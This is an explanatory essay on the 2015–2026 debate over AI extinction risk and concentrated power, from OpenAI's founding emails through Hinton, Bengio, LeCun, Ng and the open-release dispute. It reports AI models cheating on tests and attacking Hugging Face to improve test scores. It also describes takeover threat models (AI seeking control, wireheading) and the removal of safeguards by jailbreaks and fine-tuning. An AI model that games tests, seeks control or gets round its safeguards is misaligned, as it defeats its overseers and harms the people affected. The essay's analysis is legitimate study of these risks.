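OpenAI's founders had linked the two fears from the start, though mostly in private. In May 2015 Sam Altman, a technology investor, wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which draws on later court records. The founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. A few months later Musk complained of "extreme mental stress" over DeepMind and what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", in an email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

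Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that by 2017 the founders had decided a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computers it needed. In June, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that a university laboratory used to be able to compete with Google, but that the smallest cluster of computers needed to stay competitive had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he estimated that one of Google's AI groups had about 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. Whittaker published the same argument about computing power four years later, but she concluded that the industry had too much control over research, while Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" of its own.

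The founders then tried to agree on a for-profit structure, and Musk asked for a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, and argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could do the same. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk ended the negotiations nine minutes later.

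OpenAI published these emails while Musk was suing it, and it had an interest in showing him as power-hungry. The week before Sutskever and Brockman's email, Musk had written that his initial control would "change quickly" and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the votes on a large board. Their email is still useful evidence because they didn't write it for the public. They admitted that they had overlooked control because they were thinking about their own shares, and they compared this to AI experts dismissing safety because they "don't really believe that they'll build AGI".

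Brockman combined the two fears in January 2018, when he told Musk that OpenAI's duty should be to humanity and that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". But together the fears also gave the founders a reason to hurry. If someone will build AGI anyway, and whoever builds it first may dominate everyone else, people who trust themselves will want to be first. Their rivals can reason the same way, and a founder who leaves can start another company, as Musk did with xAI in 2023.

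### What became of the promise

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed not to help anyone use AI in ways that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI set no such test for the promise about power and did not define "unduly". That promise is also about how people use AI, so it doesn't clearly limit the size or influence of OpenAI itself.

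OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and later proposed to remove it from the nonprofit's oversight. Officials in Delaware and California reviewed the plan, and OpenAI changed it. Delaware's attorney general did not object to the final version, which left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The foundation owns 26% of the company, and a special class of shares would let it keep control of the board even if it sold that stake (Bracy, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026).

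The foundation's ability to restrain the company is doubtful, since mostly the same people run both. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by critics of the company, found that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, because the jury rejected his claims for being filed too late (Fortune, 2026).

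The first principle in Altman's *Our principles* (2026) is that OpenAI will work against any tendency of AI to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". Altman added that AI companies should not make the key decisions about AI alone, and that democratic processes should play a part. His main remedy is to give as many people as possible access to AI. The Decoder observed that he didn't propose a market of competing suppliers, so OpenAI could remain at the centre and still describe its work as decentralization. This is a good objection, because a billion people may use a service every day without having any say over the company that can change it, raise its price or withdraw it.

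In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for AI Now, Lévesque (2026) compared OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and concluded that all three choose money over mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. OpenAI might reply that it can't pursue its mission without the money, as its founders reasoned in 2017.

Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that Altman's principles do not repeat the promise to stop competing. Altman wrote only that there may be periods when OpenAI needs to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after Altman published the principles, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by the charter's promise.

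## Hinton and Bengio change their minds in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. By the end of May, Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, were warning that the technology they had helped create might escape human control. Both had signed the cautious 2015 letter, but neither had treated loss of control as urgent.

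### The pause letter

Bengio acted first. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, on 29 March. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

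Their main reason was that companies were racing to build systems that not even their makers could "understand, predict, or reliably control". In the letter, they also warned briefly about concentrated power, writing that decisions about building such systems should not be left to "unelected tech leaders".

The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Besides Bengio and Russell, the signatories included the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Steve Omohundro, Elon Musk and John Hopfield, who later shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton. At least three DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI did not, nor did the head of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI* found nobody from OpenAI among nearly 1,200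 early signatories.

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind later said that only the signatories would have stopped, and that nobody could have checked whether others, including China, had done the same. He added that a ten-year pause might make things worse, because chips would keep improving and a programmer at home might have as much computing power as a data centre by the time it ended. This is a problem for a long pause that covers only training. It matters much less for a six-month pause, and the signatories had also asked governments to track large concentrations of computing power.

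LeCun refused as well. "I disagree with its premise", he wrote in a tweet that he later deleted. In a public conversation with Andrew Ng that April, he called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press. He accepted that governments should regulate AI products, as they regulate cars and medicines, but he opposed regulating research. Ng thought a pause was impractical and would delay useful work in health and education. He also asked what difference six months could make if AGI was 50 years away.

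Ng's calculation depends almost entirely on the 50-year figure. Six months is 1% of 50 years but 10% of five, and the signatories feared the true figure was closer to five.

No major company paused. The letter didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4", and nobody had a reliable way to measure a model's abilities before training it. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Musk admitted in June that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to pause.

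### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May *The New York Times* published an interview in which Hinton announced that he had left Google, where he had worked half-time since 2013. He had told the company in March, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason for leaving. The other was that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He had long believed that computer models were weaker than the brain.

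His argument begins with hardware. In a Cambridge lecture on 25 May, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises, he compared digital computers with machines that, like brains, learn by using the quirks of their own physical parts. Such machines need very little power, but what each one learns works only on its own hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. Digital computers use far more energy, but engineers can run the same network, with identical weights, on thousands of them.

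Those copies can pool what they learn. Suppose n copies start with the same weights, w. Each one studies different data and calculates a change to its weights, Δw. The engineers average the changes and give every copy the result:

w(new) = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ) / n

Each copy of a model benefits from what all the copies learn. Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton comparing this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

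People can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another because no two brains have matching connections. Someone who understands quantum mechanics has to explain it in words, and the listener has to work it out again. Bengio's August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* put the speed of speech at 39 bits per second. At that speed, reading out a trillion weights of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years. Computers in a data centre can exchange that many in minutes.

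The comparison understates how quickly people share knowledge, since a speaker only has to pass on what the listener doesn't know. Averaging also works only for copies of one network that have not become too different, so two companies can't simply merge different models this way. The copies pool their learning during training, so the copies of ChatGPT talking to users in 2023 did not learn from one another's conversations as they happened. Within those limits, though, Hinton was describing a method that developers already used to train large models.

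Hinton thought the results were visible in GPT-4, which had far fewer connections than a brain but, by his estimate, knew a thousand times as much as any one person. But knowledge alone does not make a system dangerous, so he also needed an argument about goals.

Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports Hinton's argument, made at a conference on 3 May, that AI could come to seek control. Evolution gave people goals such as eating and staying alive, he said, while AI has none of its own. But sooner or later someone would give AI systems the ability to create subgoals, and the systems would find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". For example, an AI agent that books travel works better if it can read its user's email, and better still if it can spend the user's money. Hinton said a system seeking control would not need a body, because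 it could persuade people to act for it, having learned how from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli.

This is the argument Omohundro made in 2008, with a new reason to think the system making the plans might be cleverer than the people trying to stop it. The argument still depends on the system being able to act on its plans, and a chatbot in 2023 could do little except produce text. By 2026 companies routinely let AI agents work for hours with access to files, accounts and the internet, so one condition that Hinton worried about now exists.

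Hinton had no solution. He did not sign the pause letter. He told the conference that stopping AI might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this to happen because companies were competing with each other, as were the United States and China. He did not think Google had done anything wrong. His one hope was that rivals would cooperate, since an AI takeover would be bad for all of them.

That hope does not extend to concentrated power, because a ruler with an obedient AI army gains power at everyone else's expense. Hinton worried about such people too. He said that researchers would have to solve alignment in a world where some people wanted "robot soldiers", and much of the regret he expressed that May was about misuse. His summary for the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* repeats the argument about averaging weights. He was still complaining in Fortune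 (2026) that companies pursued intelligence without asking what kind of beings they were making.

### Bengio's argument about rogue AI

Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published on 22 May, is more systematic. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large part of humanity. His argument, slightly condensed, has six premises.

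1. Brains are biological machines, so people can in principle build a machine with human-level intelligence. Few scientists dispute this.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could read faster, remember more and pool the experience of its copies. *Contested:* critics doubt that these advantages add up to general superiority.
3. Developers could give such a machine goals and let it choose its own subgoals. Reinforcement learning already produces simpler systems of this kind.
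4. Such a machine could cause a catastrophe unless its goals reliably protected people. *Contested:* critics think that people could restrain it or switch it off, or that it would have no motive to harm them.
5. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee goals of that kind. *Contested:* most researchers agree about the present, but some expect engineers to solve the problem as they build better systems.
6. Once many people know how to build such a machine, someone may build a dangerous one, deliberately or by accident. *Contested:* the chance depends on how much it costs, who has access and what defences exist.

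Bengio thought the deliberate route was the simplest. A person who wants to kill millions can rarely get a nuclear weapon, but might be able to copy a program and type an instruction. ChatGPT's built-in restrictions did not reassure him, because users had found ways around them within months.

A catastrophe could also start with an acceptable request. Bengio imagined people asking an AI to fix climate change without making clear enough what counts as harm, and the AI designing a virus that kills much of the population. An AI might also learn to control its own reward. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which an animal kept pressing a lever to stimulate its brain until it died of hunger or thirst. An AI that controlled its reward might put keeping that control ahead of any instruction.

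Bengio compared AI systems to corporations to show that none of this requires malice. Society wants useful goods from a company but can only give it a cruder instruction, roughly to make as much profit as the law allows. A small company that exploits the gap between what society wants and what it asked for does limited harm, but a very powerful one can lobby to change the law. The example connects the warnings about misalignment and concentrated power, because the company gets out of control by gaining power over the people meant to restrain it.

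Each of Bengio's main claims is about what could happen, a point he repeated whenever he answered an objection. Claiming only possibility makes the argument hard to refute, but it leaves the probability unstated, so someone could accept all six premises and still put the risk at one in a thousand.

Some readers argued that by the time anyone built a rogue AI, other people would have similarly capable AI systems to defend them. Bengio responded in his questions and answers on catastrophic risk, published on 24 June. He agreed that such systems would help, but said people would first need AI they could trust. He most feared that someone would find a better algorithm, train it with the enormous computing power already available and suddenly have a system far ahead of the others. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI progresses gradually or in jumps.

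Bengio thought that the safest AI would have no goals and would only answer questions. He admitted that this was not enough, because anyone could write a small program that asks such a system how to achieve a goal and then carries out the answers. Auto-GPT had already done this with ChatGPT. In May 2023 he wrote that language models had "little or no agency". That description is now out of date, but his point that people could easily add agency still holds.

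### Why Bengio had not worried earlier

Bengio had read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* around 2019. He understood the argument, but it did not change his work. In his August essay, he explained that human-level AI had seemed decades or centuries away, and that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected great benefits long before any danger. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from existing systems, so designing safety measures in advance seemed pointless.

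ChatGPT undermined these reasons one at a time. Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it failed. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamentally new design. Bengio had argued in his papers that good reasoning would need missing ingredients, and he had spent two years on a method he hoped would supply them. In June 2023 he put 95% confidence on his new range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, and in August he put 90% on the same range for human-level AI. Both ranges begin in 2028, so neither forecast has failed yet.

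He thought there was also a psychological reason, since researchers want to believe that their work does good, and he said he had looked the other way himself. He told TIME that it was like trying to act well all his life and then learning that he had been building a bomb. He often thought about his grandchild, who was then 20 months old.

This may explain why an intelligent person could ignore an argument for years, but it isn't evidence that the argument is correct. Bengio acknowledged this and warned that people on both sides, including himself, could be biased. A researcher who has announced a dramatic change of mind also has a reputation to defend.

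Bengio's more useful point was that AI researchers should stop playing down a possible disaster out of scientific caution and prepare for it instead. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, and that the conservative course was to play it down. His colleague Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume that it would happen and prepare. Fermi was following a good rule for publishing a scientific result, but Szilard's rule was the right kind for avoiding a disaster.

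### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers wanted to make it easier for experts to admit this concern and to show them how many others shared it.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the statement. So did the three chief executives who had not signed the pause letter, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Ilya Sutskever; Peter Norvig, who had written the standard AI textbook with Russell; and professors at Chinese universities, such as Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Bengio counted more than 100 professors among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders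 from Meta had signed, and LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign this statement either.

The pause letter had asked companies to stop a specific activity in a specific way, but this statement contains no policy, date or explanation of how AI might kill everyone. An executive could therefore sign it without changing anything at work. It also doesn't mention who controls AI, and critics soon charged that warnings of this sort served the large companies.

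In 2015 a critic could say that fear of superintelligence came mostly from philosophers and rich outsiders. The statement still made that view much harder to defend after 30 May 2023, because the signatories included two of the three winners of the Turing Award for deep learning and the people running the leading laboratories. The press release went further and said that the signatories were "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Their signatures show that well-informed people take the risk seriously, but can't establish that it is among the most important, and the signatories may have had quite different probabilities in mind.

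### Would an intelligent machine want power?

LeCun's best-known objection is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He made it in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and repeated it to Ng in April 2023. He argued that people seek dominance because they belong to a social species. Species that do not live in groups lack the drive because they do not need it, and he argued that AI systems would lack it too unless engineers put it there.

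Bengio did not name LeCun in his June answers, but he responded to this argument with the one about instrumental goals, which does not assume that an AI has pride or ambition. He also noted that more than 900 species have become extinct in the last 500 years, and he used Russell's example that people are driving gorillas towards extinction, not as a goal but because they want other things more. LeCun had given a good reason to dismiss the motive familiar from films, but Hinton and Bengio were relying on a different one.

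LeCun also replied that engineers choose a system's objectives, so they can make it submissive. He thought it very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would not be clever enough to give it good objectives.

But building an AI system and controlling it are separate skills, and developers have often been better at the first. OpenAI could build ChatGPT in 2022 but could not stop users from persuading it to break its rules. Later evidence points the same way. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were apparently trying to get better test results, not to gain power over anyone. LeCun could still be right about future systems, which he expected to have new, more controllable designs.

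Bengio argued that people might not be able to simply unplug a misbehaving AI system, because software is easy to copy, the system might gain power too quickly or quietly for anyone to notice, and people who depended on its services might resist switching it off.

### How much could the models of 2023 do?

LeCun also thought that language models were a poor route to human-level intelligence. He said their understanding of reality was superficial because they learned almost entirely from text, and that their fluency made them seem more intelligent than they were. He thought they could not plan and had no proper model of the world. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a language model trains on around a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. Robots still could not clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher.

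From this he concluded that safety work on superhuman AI was premature, just as nobody could have designed a seat belt before the car was invented. Bengio had once thought the same, but he now replied that ChatGPT had over 100 million users, so AI was well past the stage of the first aeroplane, and that researchers had a fairly good idea what a superhuman system might look like. Governments are also slow and may need a head start of several years.

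Bengio agreed that the models lacked important abilities, especially careful reasoning. But billions of dollars were going into the search for those abilities, and he did not want to rely on everyone failing to find them. His view was closer to LeCun's than their tone suggested. LeCun told Ng there was "no question" that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades, and the upper end of Bengio's range was two decades.

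The claim about planning no longer holds for later systems. By 2026 the successors of GPT-4 were solving old mathematical problems and finishing software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and such jobs require planning. LeCun could answer that he was criticizing different models, since developers have added far more reinforcement learning and let the models reason at length before they reply. That is partly fair, but developers built the new systems on language models instead of replacing them. His comparison with the teenager holds up better, because models still need vastly more text than a child does to learn a language.

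Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to the word "superhuman" because it suggests that machines surpass people on a single scale of intelligence, which obscures what they can't do. A calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic, and a model that outscores most law graduates on an exam may still make mistakes that no lawyer would. Test scores can also mislead because a model may have seen similar questions in training.

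Her objection counts against any argument that infers a general ability to outwit people from high scores, and Bengio's second premise comes close to doing that. He replied that a system doesn't need to be better than people at everything. A virus has no intelligence and can kill millions. An AI that was excellent at hacking or persuasion could be dangerous even if it could not load a dishwasher. This lowers the level of ability needed for a catastrophe, but it also changes the claim, because a narrow system would probably have weaknesses that its opponents could exploit.

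Mitchell also doubted that a machine could be clever enough to threaten humanity and still misunderstand a request as badly as the machine in Bengio's climate example did. Bengio answered that a system may understand what people want and still not do it, because training has given it another goal. Language models have since made his answer more plausible. They usually understand an instruction not to cheat, but METR found in tests in 2025 that some cheated anyway.

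### The Munk Debate

The two sides met in Toronto on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. Bengio and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". LeCun and Mitchell opposed it.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said that they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three percentage points against the motion. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although nearly two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The voting system failed at the end of the evening and people had to vote by email, so a change this small may only reflect who replied.

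The motion's wording made the result harder to interpret. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% could reasonably vote for the motion, because a 1% chance of losing everyone is a serious threat, or against it, because the outcome was so unlikely. The speakers had a similar problem. Bengio and Tegmark needed to show only that a catastrophe was possible, while LeCun and Mitchell mostly argued that it was improbable or far off.

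That evening, LeCun also predicted that language models would soon be obsolete. More than three years later, the most capable public AI systems are still built on them.

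## The 2023 dispute over who should control AI

Many researchers who rejected the extinction warning in 2023 warned instead that the danger lay in the power of the companies that build AI, and some of them believed that talk of extinction was helping those companies. In July LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". Both remarks appear in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023).

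### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors reply to the pause letter

On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded to the pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its requests, such as marking synthetic images and text so that people can recognize them. But they accused the signatories of worrying about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while ignoring what companies were already doing. They said companies were exploiting workers and stealing data to make products that enriched a handful of firms, that synthetic media were spreading old prejudices and making information less reliable, and that power was becoming concentrated in a few hands.

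Their main argument was that people who describe a program as a mind with its own plans tend to blame the program when something goes wrong, rather than the managers who chose to build and sell it. The authors wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them responsible for whatever their products put out. Like the signatories, they did not want "unelected tech leaders" to make the big decisions. They also did not want AI professors to make them, because Silicon Valley funds much of the professors' research. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatized by filtering what chatbots produce.

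One co-author, Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell, who debated in Toronto), said the letter promoted priorities that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The point about responsibility is sound, but it doesn't remove the other danger. A carmaker is responsible for brakes that fail, but somebody still has to find out why they failed. Someone can hold OpenAI fully responsible for its models and also fear that OpenAI cannot control them. The statement called that danger hypothetical, which was fair in March 2023, but gave no reason to think it would stay that way.

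### Three witnesses in the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. The official record is the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Amodei spoke mostly about biological weapons. Some steps in making one require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could supply it. The models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years. He asked Congress to protect the supply of advanced chips, to require safety tests before companies release new models, and to fund research on testing, which he said was in its infancy.

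Bengio said governments can influence who has access to a powerful AI system, whether it does what people intend, how capable it is, and how much it can affect the world. He wanted licences for developers, independent audits and far more safety research. His longer text for the hearing, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), argued that lawmakers could not wait for failures and then correct them, as they usually do with loopholes in laws, because with superhuman AI people "may only have a few chances".

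Russell proposed a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He also wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that broke the rules, for example by helping terrorists build a biological weapon. He said no when asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, gave the sharpest warning about concentrated power. He described a world in which AI belongs to "one or two or three corporations that are basically governments unto themselves", and called it the true nightmare. He pressed Amodei about Google, which had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10%. Amodei answered that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about chips. He also explained that Anthropic trained its model to follow written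 ethical principles. Hawley replied that what counts as ethical would depend on who controls the technology.

Hawley's reply applies even to a perfectly aligned model, because its owner chooses the principles it follows. Amodei's point about chips was also less reassuring than he intended, because a company that cannot train its models without a larger company's computers depends on that company, whoever sits on its board. The AI Now Institute later described a similar deal between OpenAI and Microsoft, in which OpenAI got cheap computing and Microsoft got billions of dollars in spending commitments and a share of OpenAI's future revenue.

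### The charge of regulatory capture

In October Ng and LeCun attacked the kind of rules that the witnesses had proposed. They warned of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them, often to keep competitors out. Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large companies would rather not compete with free models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (quoted in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight*, 2023). In a post on 29 October, reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting to capture the regulation of their industry. He told researchers who warned of extinction that they were giving the lobbyists ammunition.

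Rules can protect large companies because the cost of obeying them doesn't shrink for smaller businesses. Suppose a compulsory safety review costs $2 million. That adds 2% for a company that has spent $100 million training a model, but a start-up that has spent $50,000 adapting someone else's model would pay 40 times what it spent on the work. Ng told a Senate forum that December that companies could use such rules to "pull up the ladder" behind them.

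Hinton replied to Ng on X that one fact didn't fit this "conspiracy theory": "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping the lobbyists. Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture, and said in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* that governments should not put off the subject until just before a disaster.

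Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show what the companies' motives were. Neither critic thought that everyone was lying. Ng wrote in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that he did not doubt the sincerity of many worried people, and VentureBeat quoted LeCun as saying that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried". At the July hearing, the two professors endorsed licences in their opening remarks, while the chief executive asked for tests.

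The critics also had possible commercial motives. LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving away its Llama models. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that Meta might want Llama to become a standard platform, as Google's Android is for phones, and earn money from services built on it. It also argued that LeCun was eminent enough to choose his employer and probably meant what he said. Ng's AI Fund invested in AI start-ups, which benefit from free models.

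The likely effect of the rules matters more than anyone's motive. Bengio wanted governments to concentrate on models trained with enormous computing power, so a student's project or a small company's own model would face lighter controls. This answers part of the objection, but LeCun was right that the proposals would limit the release of large free models for start-ups to adapt. Bengio had told the senators that an immediate step would be to "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models".

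### Ng's alternative

Ng (2023) argued in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared a model to an electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can run a dangerous medical device or an armed drone. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons, and he thought they should treat AI the same way, with stricter rules for products that reach more people.

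The comparison works well for a hospital's diagnostic software, which a regulator can inspect before doctors use it, but less well for a general model that a criminal can put to a new use by typing a sentence. Models can also cause harm before they become products. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in 2026 during testing, a stage that Ng's approach would have left largely unregulated.

Ng also estimated the chance that AI would take over and kill everyone within 100 years. A leading system would have to adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%), other AI systems would have to fail to stop it (less than 1%), and it would have to gain the means to kill everybody (less than 1%). Multiplying gives

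0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

or one in ten million. Ng presented this as an illustration of the method and admitted that his assumptions were debatable.

Like Bengio's four probabilities, these steps show where people disagree, but each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. For example, an AI that has hidden a murderous goal from its makers is probably better than average at hiding it from other AI systems. With 1%, 20% and 10% instead, the product is one in 5,000, or 2,000 times higher. Ng justified his first figure partly by saying that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. But as Bengio had replied to Melanie Mitchell, a system may know what people want and still not do it.

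He had a stronger reply to Amodei on biological weapons. He wrote that ChatGPT can explain how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard. Making a weapon likewise requires difficult laboratory work that a chatbot's advice does not replace.

### The case for open release

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared in October 2023 and collected more than 1,800 signatures. LeCun and Ng signed it, as did staff of Meta and of Mistral, a French company that released open-weight models. Critics of the industry also signed, including Amba Kak of AI Now and Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing errors in face recognition. These people agreed on little else about AI. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release models, and that people could abuse open ones. But they called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that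 only tight corporate control could protect society.

They argued that openness would let independent researchers study the models and find faults, let regulators and the public hold developers to account, and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. LeCun added a political reason, writing that if governments regulated open models out of existence, a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet".

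The argument about research has held up best. Someone who has a model's weights can examine its internal workings and experiment on them, which is impossible through a chat window. Even Bengio said in a 2025 talk that his own group used released models for safety research (*AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*).

Ng went further and compared open models with open-source software, which is often very secure because anybody can spot flaws and programmers quickly fix them. The comparison has two weaknesses. Programmers can read software line by line, but a model consists of billions of numbers whose workings, as Russell told the Senate, "remain a mystery". A fix also protects only the people who install it, and a criminal with a copy of a model has no reason to install an update that makes it refuse his requests.

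Competition did grow. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, so a company in almost any country could build on them without permission from OpenAI or Google. But the leading open models were Chinese, and the three companies with the strongest public models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were all based in California. This is close to the geographic concentration that LeCun had feared, although regulation had not eliminated open models. That difference matters because people can keep and modify an open model even if its maker later changes its terms or goes out of business.

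Openness reduces dependence less than its supporters hoped. A few companies still own the resources for building the largest models, as Whittaker argued in 2021 and the AI Now Institute (2025) repeated. A user who downloads a large model still needs expensive chips to run it and may end up renting them from one of those companies. The user also depends on the developer for the next model, which the developer can choose not to release.

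### Why a release is permanent

Bengio objects to open release partly because it lets others remove a model's safeguards. Developers use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model usually retains the harmful knowledge it gained in pre-training. Anyone who has the weights can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. In December 2023, Bengio said in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that people had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for only a few hundred dollars.

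With a closed model, the company can watch for misuse, close an account or switch the system off. Once a model is released openly, copies sit on many machines and nobody knows where they all are. Russell's proposal to recall dangerous systems from the market would not work on those copies. Bengio noted that governments keep track of uranium, and thought they should keep track of the most advanced models too. He wanted a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, to decide whether a model could be released, though he didn't want to ban every release.

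Hinton was blunter when LeCun joked about whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He suggested that people "open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer". LeCun replied that AI is designed to make people smarter, not to wipe out cities (Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*). Hinton's comparison is exaggerated, because released models, unlike nuclear weapons, have many everyday uses. But LeCun's answer was about what designers intend, and someone else with a copy of a model can use it for a different purpose.

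LeCun gave a better answer in an interview with the journalist Billy Perrigo. If somebody builds a bad AI, he said, other people will have good AIs that are smarter and can stop it, much as society has police and armies. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have one if everyone could download the same AI.

Whether LeCun is right depends on the kind of attack. In computer security, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find and repair weaknesses first. Ng expected defenders to have the advantage, though he worried about cases like a hostile state attacking a small regional bank. In biology, defence may take much longer than attack, since a dangerous virus could spread while governments were still testing and making a vaccine.

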